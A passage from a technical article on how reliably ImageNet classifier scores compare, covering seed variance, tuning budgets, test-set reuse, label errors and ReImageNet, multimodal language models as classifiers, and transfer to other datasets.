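where z is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean, and Φ(z) is the chance that a single score falls below x. Averaging over this distribution gives the expected best score, which is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean for 3 runs, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 2.51 for 100. For the A2 experiment, that is 79.72 + 2.51 × 0.10 = 79.97%, and the observed maximum was 79.98%. The best of the 100 networks therefore doesn't need to be a better model. Chance alone predicts its score almost exactly.

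The formula also works for Picard's experiments, including one that trained a small ResNet with 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes:

| Experiment | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | Expected best | Observed best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary pretraining | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 75.70% | 75.69% |
| ResNet-50, pretraining without labels | 50 | 75.15% | 0.08 | 75.33% | 75.35% |
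| Vision transformer, pretraining without labels | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 77.08% | 77.09% |
| Small ResNet on CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 90.02% | 0.23 | 90.91% | 90.83% |

On CIFAR-10 the luckiest seed beat the unluckiest by 1.8 points, which Picard notes would pass for a significant improvement in many papers.

It is reasonable to assume that an image classifier's scores across random seeds follow a normal distribution. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) trained ResNets and vision transformers on four datasets smaller than ImageNet, using 100 seeds for each of 28 combinations of network and dataset. Sixteen of the 28 sets of scores were consistent with a normal distribution, ten deviated from it mildly, and two deviated clearly.

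McNemar's test doesn't protect against this kind of selection. The best and worst A2 runs are 0.48 points apart, or 240 images. With 5,000 disagreements, as in the worked example, the standard deviation of the gap would be about 71 images, or 0.14 points. The test would then give a z of about 240 / 71 = 3.4, which looks like strong evidence of a difference, even though the architecture, recipe and data are identical. The test is only valid for models picked before anyone saw their scores.

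Teams can select lucky runs without meaning to. Picard points out that every small change to a network or its settings also reshuffles the random numbers. A researcher who tries 50 changes that make no difference and keeps the best result has in effect tried 50 seeds. Wightman and colleagues took some precautions. They searched a coarse grid of settings and always used the network from the end of training instead of the best one along the way. One of their A1 runs reached 80.54% with a slightly different test crop, but they considered that score overfitted and advised against reporting it. (A whole field can also overfit a test set by using it for years, which is a separate problem.)

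### Unequal tuning budgets

The same arithmetic applies when a team tries different training settings instead of different seeds. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every tuning budget, not just the best score found. If a team picks n settings at random, the expected best score is

E[best of n] = Σ v × (F(v)ⁿ − F₋(v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the scores v from all the team's trials. F(v) is the share of trials that scored v or less, and F₋(v) is the share that scored less than v. The bracketed term is the probability that v is the best of the n scores.

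The four learning-rate results for ResNet-50 given earlier (78.24%, 79.16%, 79.63% and 79.85%) can serve as a small example if we treat them as random picks. For n = 1, the formula gives the plain average, 79.22%. For n = 2, it weights the four scores by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 79.55%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that this estimate tends to be too low, because the formula allows the same trial to be picked twice, which wastes part of the budget. The paper derived an unbiased estimate, which here averages the better score from each of the six pairs of different trials and gives 79.66%.

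Unequal budgets can create a winner out of nothing. Suppose two architectures are equally good, and a random setting gives either of them a score with a mean of 79.0% and a standard deviation of 0.5. A team tries 50 settings for its own architecture and 3 for the baseline. The expected best scores are

new architecture: 79.0 + 2.25 × 0.5 = 80.1%

baseline: 79.0 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 79.4%

The new architecture appears to win by 0.7 points, which is far outside the sampling error, but the lead may come from tuning it more thoroughly than the baseline. Unlike a lead from a lucky seed, much of a lead from tuning could survive on new images, because some settings really are better than others. A fresh test set therefore wouldn't reveal the unequal tuning. A fair comparison requires tuning the baseline just as thoroughly.

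Even when architectures get equal tuning budgets, the size of the budget can decide which one wins. Suppose one architecture has a mean accuracy of 79.5% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points across settings, while another is more sensitive to settings, with a mean of 79.0% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points. After three settings each, the first has the higher expected best accuracy, 79.7% to 79.5%. After 30, the second leads by 80.2% to 79.9%.

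Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and a convolutional network that classified sentences by sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about 10 settings, and the network did better with larger budgets. Reporting only each model's best score from the 50 settings would have shown the network winning. The team also checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference against its list of details worth reporting, and none included them all.

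### Where the variation comes from

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured sources of variation on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 image classification. They changed one source at a time, 200 times each, while keeping the others fixed. Drawing a new sample of training and test data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the order of the training examples. They also repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times with each of three common search methods, which on average caused about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

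If a team tunes a network once and then averages its results over many sets of starting weights, the average still depends on that one round of tuning and one split of the data. In the most favourable of the five tasks, averaging over as many as 100 sets of starting weights was only about as reliable as repeating the whole process, including tuning, twice.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, asked whether networks trained with different seeds really differ in quality. In one experiment, Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and trained a small ResNet 60,000 times. The quarter of the networks that scored highest on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. Retraining until the score goes up would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

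Jordan's explanation is that each network's mistakes are nearly independent of one another. Every image behaves like a coin with its own bias. If a share εᵢ of training runs misclassify image i, the variance between seeds is

variance = (1 / n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Images that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, add nothing to the spread between seeds. This is why that spread is only 0.10 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while the ordinary sampling formula gives 0.18. The formula also includes the variation from drawing a different set of images, which could have more or fewer hard ones. On CIFAR-10, it overestimated the variance between seeds by a factor of about 2.5.

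Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but their true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had an estimated standard deviation of 0.034 points. True differences in quality therefore account for about 8% of the variance in scores (0.034² / 0.118²), and the other 92% comes from the limited number of test images.

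The two studies seem to disagree about the ordinary sampling formula because they varied different things. Bouthillier and colleagues redrew the data and found that the formula fitted their results well, while Jordan kept the test images fixed and changed only the seed. Both found that the size of the test set limits what a benchmark can measure. Jordan's results suggest that a team choosing a model to deploy can usually train it once. Bouthillier and colleagues were comparing methods, where even meaningless variation in the scores can make the worse method score higher.

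Jordan's result also makes the paired test more useful for comparing architectures. Much of the disagreement between two networks comes from the same kind of random variation on individual images that separates one seed from another, so McNemar's test already accounts for most of the seed noise. If the ResNet-18 estimate holds for both networks in the earlier example, the standard error of the gap rises only from 0.141 to √(0.141² + 2 × 0.034²) = 0.149 points, and z falls from 2.83 to 2.7. Adding the full 0.10 points of seed variation for each network would count most of it twice. This calculation assumes both recipes are fixed, so it doesn't cover the uncertainty from tuning.

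In some cases, certain seeds do produce better models. True accuracy across Jordan's ResNet-18s had a standard deviation of 0.18 points on ObjectNet, 0.18 on ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions of the ImageNet classes) and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch. Networks with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs can therefore differ noticeably on unusual images. Very short training runs and unstable fine-tuning also produced real differences between seeds.

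Other measures can vary much more across seeds than accuracy does. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, which is based on mathematical proofs that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer. The standard deviation of certified robustness across ten seeds was 28.8 points, compared with 0.1 for ordinary accuracy in Picard's study.

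### Averages over a few seeds

Papers that report several seeds usually report three or five, which is too few to estimate the spread precisely. In *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026), two versions of a system averaged 85.27% and 85.17% on ImageNet-R over three seeds. The 95% interval for the 0.1-point gap runs from −0.62 to +0.82 points. It is this wide because the standard error is multiplied by 4.3 for three pairs of runs, compared with about 2 for a hundred. The result is consistent with a tie or a clear win for either version.

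The choice of statistical test can also determine whether a difference counts as significant. *AgroVisNet* (2026) compares a new network for recognising plant diseases with six pretrained ones, using the same five seeds for each. The new network beat every competitor on all five seeds. Its advantage was significant under a paired t-test, which uses the size of each difference, but not under the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses only the direction of the differences and the ranking of their sizes. With five pairs, a two-sided Wilcoxon test can never reach the usual 5% threshold, because if two networks were equally good, all five seeds would still favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%.

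A small spread between seeds is also weak evidence that a result would hold up on other images. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, found standard deviations below 0.5 points when it ran one model three times, but warns against using them to decide whether two models differ. All three runs used the same test items, so the standard deviations don't reflect the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of test items. For model comparisons, the benchmark provides intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling those items.

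## Checking the test set for reuse and wrong labels

The calculations in the previous section assume that nobody picked a model by looking at its test score and that the labels are correct. Neither assumption holds for ImageNet. Researchers have tuned models on the same 50,000 validation images for more than a decade, and annotators who rechecked the labels in 2026 rejected about one in eight. Reuse seems to have had little effect on how the models rank, but wrong labels can change the ranking, mainly when the models learned their classes in different ways.

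### What repeated testing could do

Many teams use the validation images both to choose a model and to report its score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives examples from widely used code. PyTorch's official ImageNet example measures validation accuracy after every epoch and keeps the best version of the network, and the code published with DeiT labels the validation set "test" in its output. Other teams then build on versions that scored well partly by chance, so small gains from luck could add up across the field.

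Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give two rough formulas for how far test scores could stray from true accuracy after researchers test k models on n images:

models fixed in advance: √(ln k / n)

models chosen in light of earlier scores: √(k / n)

For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, the first formula gives 1.2 points and the second gives 14. The second is a worst case, which someone could approach by testing many weak models, keeping those that happened to do well on the test images, and combining their predictions by vote. If ordinary research worked like that, much of the apparent progress on ImageNet could be false.

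### ImageNet-V2, a second test set

The direct way to check the effect of reusing a test set is to test the same models on new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-V2, a new test set of 10,000 images, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Crowd workers then saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. Every grid also included some of the original validation images, so the team could measure how often workers selected those. For each class, the team drew ten new images with a similar spread of selection rates to the originals and removed mistakes by hand.

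Every model did much worse on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order barely changed:

| Model | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
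| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The drop for any model has three possible parts:

original score − new score = adaptation to the old images + difference in difficulty + sampling error

Sampling error is at most about one point with 10,000 images, so it can't explain the drop. To separate the other two parts, Recht and colleagues looked at how the drop varied between models. Newer models come after more years of tuning on the validation images. If that tuning were responsible, they should lose the most. Instead, the scores closely followed a straight line:

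new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is greater than 1, so each point gained on the old images went with a gain of slightly more than a point on the new ones. The line also fits a result from after the study. For the 100 ResNet-50 runs in the previous section, it predicts an average of 68.3% on ImageNet-V2, and the measured average was 68.0%.

The more likely cause of the drop is that the new images are harder. Recht and colleagues made two other test sets from the same pool of candidates. When they took the ten images per class that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. When they sampled from all images that at least 70% of workers had selected, it was 3.2 points lower. On ImageNet-V2, it was 11.8 points lower. Changing how people filtered correctly labelled photographs therefore moved accuracy by about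 14 points, as much as the gap between the least and most accurate post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. An accuracy of 80% on ImageNet describes performance on one selection of images, so an engineer shouldn't expect the same figure on other images.

The experiment doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. If reusing the test set had raised every score by the same amount, the line would look the same. Such an increase wouldn't affect the choice between models, but it would matter to someone who relied on the score itself.

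### Why reuse did less harm than expected

Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because the organisers usually split one set of images or records at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. The two parts are then equally hard, so a model that does better on the public part does so either by luck or because it was adapted to that part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions and found little sign of adaptation. Among the 34 scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely in all but one, where the organisers had not split the data properly.

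The best entries are the most likely to have adapted to the public test set, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% in the four largest of these competitions. In two of them, the public and private scores differed by about one point, but only one had a higher public score, as overfitting would produce. The clearest failures in the other competitions involved very small or badly split test sets, including one with 90 public examples.

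Mania and colleagues offer an explanation: image classifiers make similar mistakes. If two models with error rates e₁ and e₂ made their mistakes independently, the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong would be

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

If two models each had 75.6% accuracy, the average in the study, and made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 63% of the images. Over all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models, independence would give an average of 62%, but the measured average was 85%. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. Testing a model that behaves much like the previous one adds less chance of a lucky high score, so testing 1,000 similar models carries about the same risk of one as testing far fewer independent models.

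Having many classes also reduces overfitting to a reused test set, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt argue in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019). Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one when there are two classes, but leaves 999 possibilities when there are 1,000, so test scores reveal less about the labels.

### Gaps of a few tenths of a point

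These results support trusting differences of several points, but not the small gaps at the top of a leaderboard. Mania and colleagues calculate that researchers could test about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the similarity between models raises that number about fourfold. But even a single model's score doesn't have a 95% chance of being within 0.3 points, because sampling error exceeds 0.3 points about 12% of the time. Comparing models on the same images measures the gap between them more precisely, but a model selected using those images still has an advantage.

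PNASNet-5 scored 0.4 points higher than NASNet-A on the original images, but the two were level on ImageNet-V2. The lead may have come from adaptation to the original images, or it may be real but too small to confirm with ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images.

Small gaps are least reliable when only one team has tuned on the test images. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. For each architecture they repeatedly tried 30 random settings, then chose the best one either on separate validation data or directly on the test data. On CIFAR-10, choosing on the test data raised the average score by 0.08 to 0.18 points:

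| Network | Tuned on separate images | Tuned on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44 | 93.61% | 93.73% |
| VGG-15 | 93.58% | 93.71% |

ResNet-44 is slightly ahead in both columns. But if only the VGG-15 team had tuned on the test images, VGG-15 would have appeared to win by 0.1 points. Across all five tasks, 18 of 40 models overtook a rival when only that model was tuned on the test data and its rivals used separate data, compared with two when every model was tuned on the test data.

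Most ImageNet papers report scores on the images they tuned on, so their scores are mostly comparable. A team that keeps those images for a single final test will probably look slightly worse than it should. The size of this disadvantage on ImageNet is unknown because Fregonara and colleagues didn't test it there. They also tried settings at random, and researchers who use each result to choose the next setting may overfit more.

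### Earlier corrections to the labels

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as a mistake, and new images won't fix that if people label them in the same way. The original organisers found images by searching for a class name and asked crowd workers to confirm that the class was present. Each image kept one label, usually the search term, even if it showed several things. A photograph of a desk might have the label "computer mouse", and a model that answered "computer keyboard" would be marked wrong even if the photograph showed both.

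Lucas Beyer and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet validation set in 2020 and allowed several labels per image. Their measure, ReaL accuracy, counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label. The corrected-label scores for ResNet-50 in the previous section use this measure. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in several popular test sets, including the labels of 5,440 ImageNet images. In 2022 Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues studied the mistakes that strong models still made, and documented overlapping classes and duplicate images. Some pairs of classes, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", mean practically the same thing.

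### ReImageNet

The most thorough correction so far is ReImageNet, released in August 2026. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 related groups so that an annotator could learn the differences between similar classes, such as kinds of terrier, before labelling any. For each class, the annotator studied the images and wrote a definition that fitted them, because some class names did not match their images. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

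The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 classes and stood out at first glance. The team had first planned to label every object, but some were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Software suggested boxes and listed the 20 classes that OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned images, rated most likely. To check consistency, the team gave several annotators the same images without telling them. In a second pass, still under way at publication, annotators revisited the images with suggestions from multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images as well as text).

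Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and that 3.8% show no ImageNet class at all. Their counts give a fuller breakdown:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid class, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
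| Several valid classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No valid class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The second, fourth and fifth rows add up to 12.1%, so the 12% apparently includes the images with no valid class.

By these counts, a classifier that always named a valid class could match the original label on at most 28,685 + 15,279 = 43,964 images, or 87.9%. Any higher score requires matching labels that the annotators rejected. CoCa's 91.0% is 45,500 images, so if the annotators are right, at least 1,500 of its "correct" answers are wrong. This makes it hard to tell whether a rise from 91% to 92% would be an improvement.

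ReImageNet's labels can also be wrong. All the annotators are European, and none is an expert on the many animal species in ImageNet. A mistake in a shared class definition affects every image of that class. Some rejected labels may describe objects that are present but too inconspicuous to count under the new rule. In four earlier corrections, between 11% and 21.6% of images had several labels, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet.

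Such choices can change a score a lot. EVA-02, a vision transformer near the top of the timm results, scores 96.3% with one earlier set of corrected labels and 84.7% with another. Those two sets cover different samples of the validation images, but EVA-02 scores about 91% on both samples with the ReImageNet labels. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same set of corrected labels.

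ImageNet-V2 has wrong labels too. Volkov and colleagues estimate at least 436 out of 10,000, based on images where two very different models predict the same class but the label is different.

### A ranking that changes with the labels

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models with both sets of labels, using the 48,114 images that have at least one valid class. A prediction counts as correct under the new labels if it matches any of them. Eight of the models are:

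| Model | How it assigns a class | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EfficientNetV2 | trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| SigLIP2-g | compares the image with class names | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
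| DINOv3 | finds the most similar training images | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| SigLIP2 | compares the image with class names | 85.82% | 88.43% | 2.61 |
| SigLIP | compares the image with class names | 84.87% | 87.86% | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | describes the image in words | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |

The SigLIP models learned from captioned images, as CLIP did. With the original labels, EfficientNetV2 is 0.33 points ahead of SigLIP2-g and 1.25 ahead of SigLIP2. With the corrected labels, it trails SigLIP2-g by 0.76 points and SigLIP2 by 0.20. DINOv3 drops from third to last among these four models and also falls behind the older SigLIP. SigLIP2-g's new lead over EfficientNetV2 is too large to be sampling error, but SigLIP2's lead is only about 100 images and could be chance.

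SigLIP2-g's lead over EfficientNetV2 comes mostly from the images with wrong labels. Multiplying each group's accuracy by its number of images gives a total lead of about 370 images. Roughly 250 of these are among the 4,150 images that have a valid class but a wrong original label. On the other 44,000, the two models are nearly level.

Accepting several answers per image doesn't explain the reversal. On the 31,448 images with exactly one valid class, SigLIP2-g still leads EfficientNetV2, 89.7% to 88.8%. A more serious objection is that the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which was trained on captions, as SigLIP was. If those suggestions influenced them, the new labels would favour the models that moved up.

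This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a smaller set of labels from a wildlife expert moved the gap between the models in the same direction by a much larger amount. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested models on 159 images from four classes in the weasel family. With these labels, EVA-02 rose from 73.6% to 80.5%, while the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from 67.9% to 91.8%. The sample is small, however, and comes from an unusually badly labelled part of ImageNet.

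### Why models trained on ImageNet labels gain least

The training and validation labels came from the same procedure, so they contain similar mistakes. A network trained on those labels can learn the mistakes along with the classes. If photographs of one animal often have another animal's name in the training set, the network will tend to use the wrong name, which will often count as correct under the original validation labels. The network can also learn which of several objects in a typical scene is likely to be the label. A model trained on captions has had less opportunity to learn these patterns.

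On the 4,150 images that have a valid class but originally had a wrong label, EVA-02 named a valid class about 1,400 times. The original labels counted those answers as mistakes, so correcting the labels should have raised its score by nearly three points. The score rose by only 0.05 points, or about 24 images, so nearly 1,400 other answers must have gone from right to wrong. That can only happen where the model had given the rejected label. EVA-02 therefore repeated the original mistake on at least a third of these images, far more than it could have by guessing among 1,000 classes.

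DINOv3 learned from images without labels, but gained little because of how Volkov and colleagues used it. They classified each validation image by finding the 11 most similar training images, so its predictions depended on the training labels. They also chose 11 for its accuracy on the corrected validation labels. This is a small case of tuning on the test set, and it can only have helped DINOv3's corrected score.

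The models also differ in size and training data, so the reversal isn't evidence for one architecture over another. EVA-02, EfficientNet-L2 and EfficientNetV2 all learned from ImageNet labels, and their order stayed the same, though the gap between the first and the last shrank from 4.3 to 3.2 points. The original labels are probably good enough to rank two architectures trained on ImageNet in the same way, unless the gap between them is small. Corrected labels give a much fairer comparison when one model was trained on ImageNet labels and the other matches images with class names.

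### Multimodal language models as classifiers

An engineer may also consider asking a multimodal language model what a picture shows, instead of training a classifier. Scores for these models need extra care, because the way the evaluator asks the question can matter more than which model answers it. Kisel and colleagues compared three formats:

- In multiple choice, the model picks from four class names, one of which is correct.
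- In the closed format, it picks from all 1,000 class names.
- In the open format, it describes the image freely, and software finds the class name closest in meaning.

They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, one image from each of 625 classes. Its accuracy against the original labels depended heavily on the wrong options:

| Options offered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The label and three random classes | 99.6% |
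| The label and three classes with similar names | 95.9% |
| The label and three classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

Random options are usually easy to rule out. If the picture shows a dog and the other choices are a teapot, a bridge and a violin, the model can answer correctly without identifying the breed. An ordinary classifier always chooses among all 1,000 classes, so only the last row is comparable with its score. The 99.6% would look like a record by a wide margin if a leaderboard listed it without the test format.

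The format can also change which model wins. On a larger set of 31,250 images, InternVL3.5 beat LLaVA-OneVision by 64.1% to 43.4% in the closed format and lost by 59.2% to 62.0% in the open one. In about 27% of cases, LLaVA-OneVision gave an answer that wasn't on the list, which the closed format counts as wrong. Replacing those answers with the closest listed class raised its score to 52.7%.

Seemingly minor changes to how the models were prompted also had large effects. When Kisel and colleagues asked for a class's number instead of its name, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.0% and GPT-4o's from 74.2% to 70.2%. Sending ten images of the same class in one request, instead of a random mixture, raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0% and GPT-4o's from 75.8% to 86.0%, because the models tended to give the whole batch the same label. These higher scores are misleading because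 a real application wouldn't usually sort its images by class.

Corrected labels narrow the gap between these models and conventional classifiers but don't close it. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, scores 77.6% on ReImageNet, almost 14 points below EVA-02. Volkov and colleagues tested it in the open format, which may understate its accuracy. GPT-4o scored 70.9% in that format, but 76.4% when it chose from the full list and software corrected any unlisted answers. Neither study includes the strongest multimodal models of late 2026, so an engineer considering one should test it on the actual list of classes, with one image per request.

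## Checking that the ranking holds for other images and other hardware

An architecture that leads on ImageNet usually also leads on other everyday photographs, though often by less. Its lead can disappear on specialised images, such as X-rays, satellite pictures or photographs of diseased leaves. Speed needs a separate check on the actual hardware, which may be slower than the chip in the paper, because two networks with the same number of operations can run at very different speeds.

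### Where the ranking carries over

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 convolutional networks on 12 other datasets, including flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, food and textures. The networks scored between 71.6% and 80.8% on ImageNet. One point of accuracy means more at 98% than at 50%, so the team converted each accuracy p to log odds before averaging over the datasets:

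logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Going from 50% to 51% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, while going from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them. The team then measured how closely these averages followed ImageNet accuracy, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect straight line and 0 means no linear relationship:

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen, with a new classifier on top | 0.99 |
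| Fine-tuned on the new images | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch on the new images | 0.55 |

The last figure covers datasets with very different correlations. For the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, the correlation was 0.29, which could be due to chance. For the larger ones, it was 0.86.

Kornblith and colleagues found the 0.99 correlation for frozen networks after retraining all 16 networks with the same settings. With publicly available weights, the correlation was low and no longer significant. They traced this to four training choices, including label smoothing and dropout (switching off random values during training). These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point, but they affected the frozen networks' results on other datasets about as much as switching from the best architecture to the worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect. ImageNet rank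 is therefore a poor guide for an engineer who plans to freeze a downloaded network, especially since many modern recipes use label smoothing.

The advantage of a better architecture doesn't depend entirely on its ImageNet weights. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, Inception-v4 scored highest of the 16 networks both when fine-tuned (93.3%) and when trained from scratch (92.7%).

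Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, set up a harsher test. They used LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned web images, to build a dataset with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class. It is similar in scale to ImageNet but different in almost every other way. They dropped every class that overlapped with ImageNet, then used a language model to find captions that resembled the dictionary definition of each remaining class. Nobody checked the labels, so they contain far more mistakes than ImageNet's. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97% of the time.

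Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on the new dataset, with the same tuning budget for each. They fixed the rules in advance because they knew the ImageNet order and might otherwise have kept tuning until the results matched it. The order was the same as on ImageNet, from EfficientNetV2-L, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B/16 at the top to VGG-19 and AlexNet at the bottom. Accuracy fell from 57–85% on ImageNet to about 40–60%, but the relative gains barely changed. The best network's accuracy was 1.49 times AlexNet's on ImageNet (0.85 / 0.57) and about 1.5 times AlexNet's on the new dataset (0.60 / 0.40).

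This is strong evidence that large differences carry over, but weaker evidence that small ones do, since the nine architectures span 28 points on ImageNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. Each architecture started from its own published training recipe, such as 90 epochs with simple settings for AlexNet and 600 epochs with Mixup and CutMix for ConvNeXt-L. The ranking that carried over was therefore of architectures together with their recipes.

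### Leads that shrink after fine-tuning

A lead can point in the same direction on new images and still become too small to matter. Wightman and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on five other datasets, starting from weights that different ImageNet recipes had produced:

| Dataset | Test images | PyTorch baseline | A1 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (no fine-tuning) | 50,000 | 76.1% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
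| iNaturalist 2019 (plants and animals) | 3,003 | 73.2% | 73.9% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 86.6% | 86.9% | 85.3% |
| Stanford Cars | 8,041 | 92.5% | 92.7% | 92.5% |
| Flowers-102 | 6,149 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 97.6% |

A1 beats the baseline by 4.3 points on ImageNet but by at most 0.7 points on the other five datasets. On Stanford Cars, it classifies only about 16 more images correctly, which could easily be chance. High scores leave less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the drop, because A1 also reduces errors by a smaller percentage on the other datasets. It makes 18% fewer errors than the baseline on ImageNet, 6% fewer on CIFAR-10, and less than 3% fewer on each of the other four.

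The A3 recipe is 2.0 points better than the baseline on ImageNet but 1.3 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 points worse on CIFAR-10. Wightman and colleagues suggest that training on smaller images may be the cause. A2, the middle recipe, did best on iNaturalist with 75.0%, although it classified only about 33 more images correctly than A1.

All these results are for one architecture, so they show what can happen to an advantage that comes from the training recipe. If a leaderboard gap between two architectures is mostly due to training, little of it may remain after both are fine-tuned.

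### Specialised images

All 12 datasets in the 2018 study consisted of images from the web, as Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out. They chose six datasets that organisations had collected for a practical purpose and fine-tuned 19 networks on each, tuning the learning rate, weight decay, optimizer and schedule. They then fitted a straight line to the results of the networks with more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. The last column below multiplies its slope by ten, with every dataset's own measure on a scale from 0 to 100:

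| Dataset | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Expected gain from 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.17 | 1.1 |
| Melanoma in skin images | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.0 |

On four of the six datasets, networks that score ten points higher on ImageNet tend to score at most half a point higher. The satellite images are weak evidence because every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% on them, which left almost no room for improvement.

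On the eye images, however, there was plenty of room for improvement, and better training and more data helped a lot, while a newer architecture did not. Scores on this task measure agreement with clinicians' grades, where 1 is perfect. Fang and colleagues raised ResNet-50 to 0.896 with larger images, more augmentation and extra training data, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890 with similar changes. Their original models had scored at least 0.03 lower. The winner of the public competition reached 0.936 with an ensemble and several other changes.

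On the skin images, ImageNet accuracy predicted classification accuracy better than it predicted AUC, the measure the competition used.

ImageNet rank was even less predictive for chest X-rays. *CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) trained 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 X-rays, and compared their ranking there with their ranking on ImageNet. The rank correlation was 0.08 without pretraining and 0.06 with it, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

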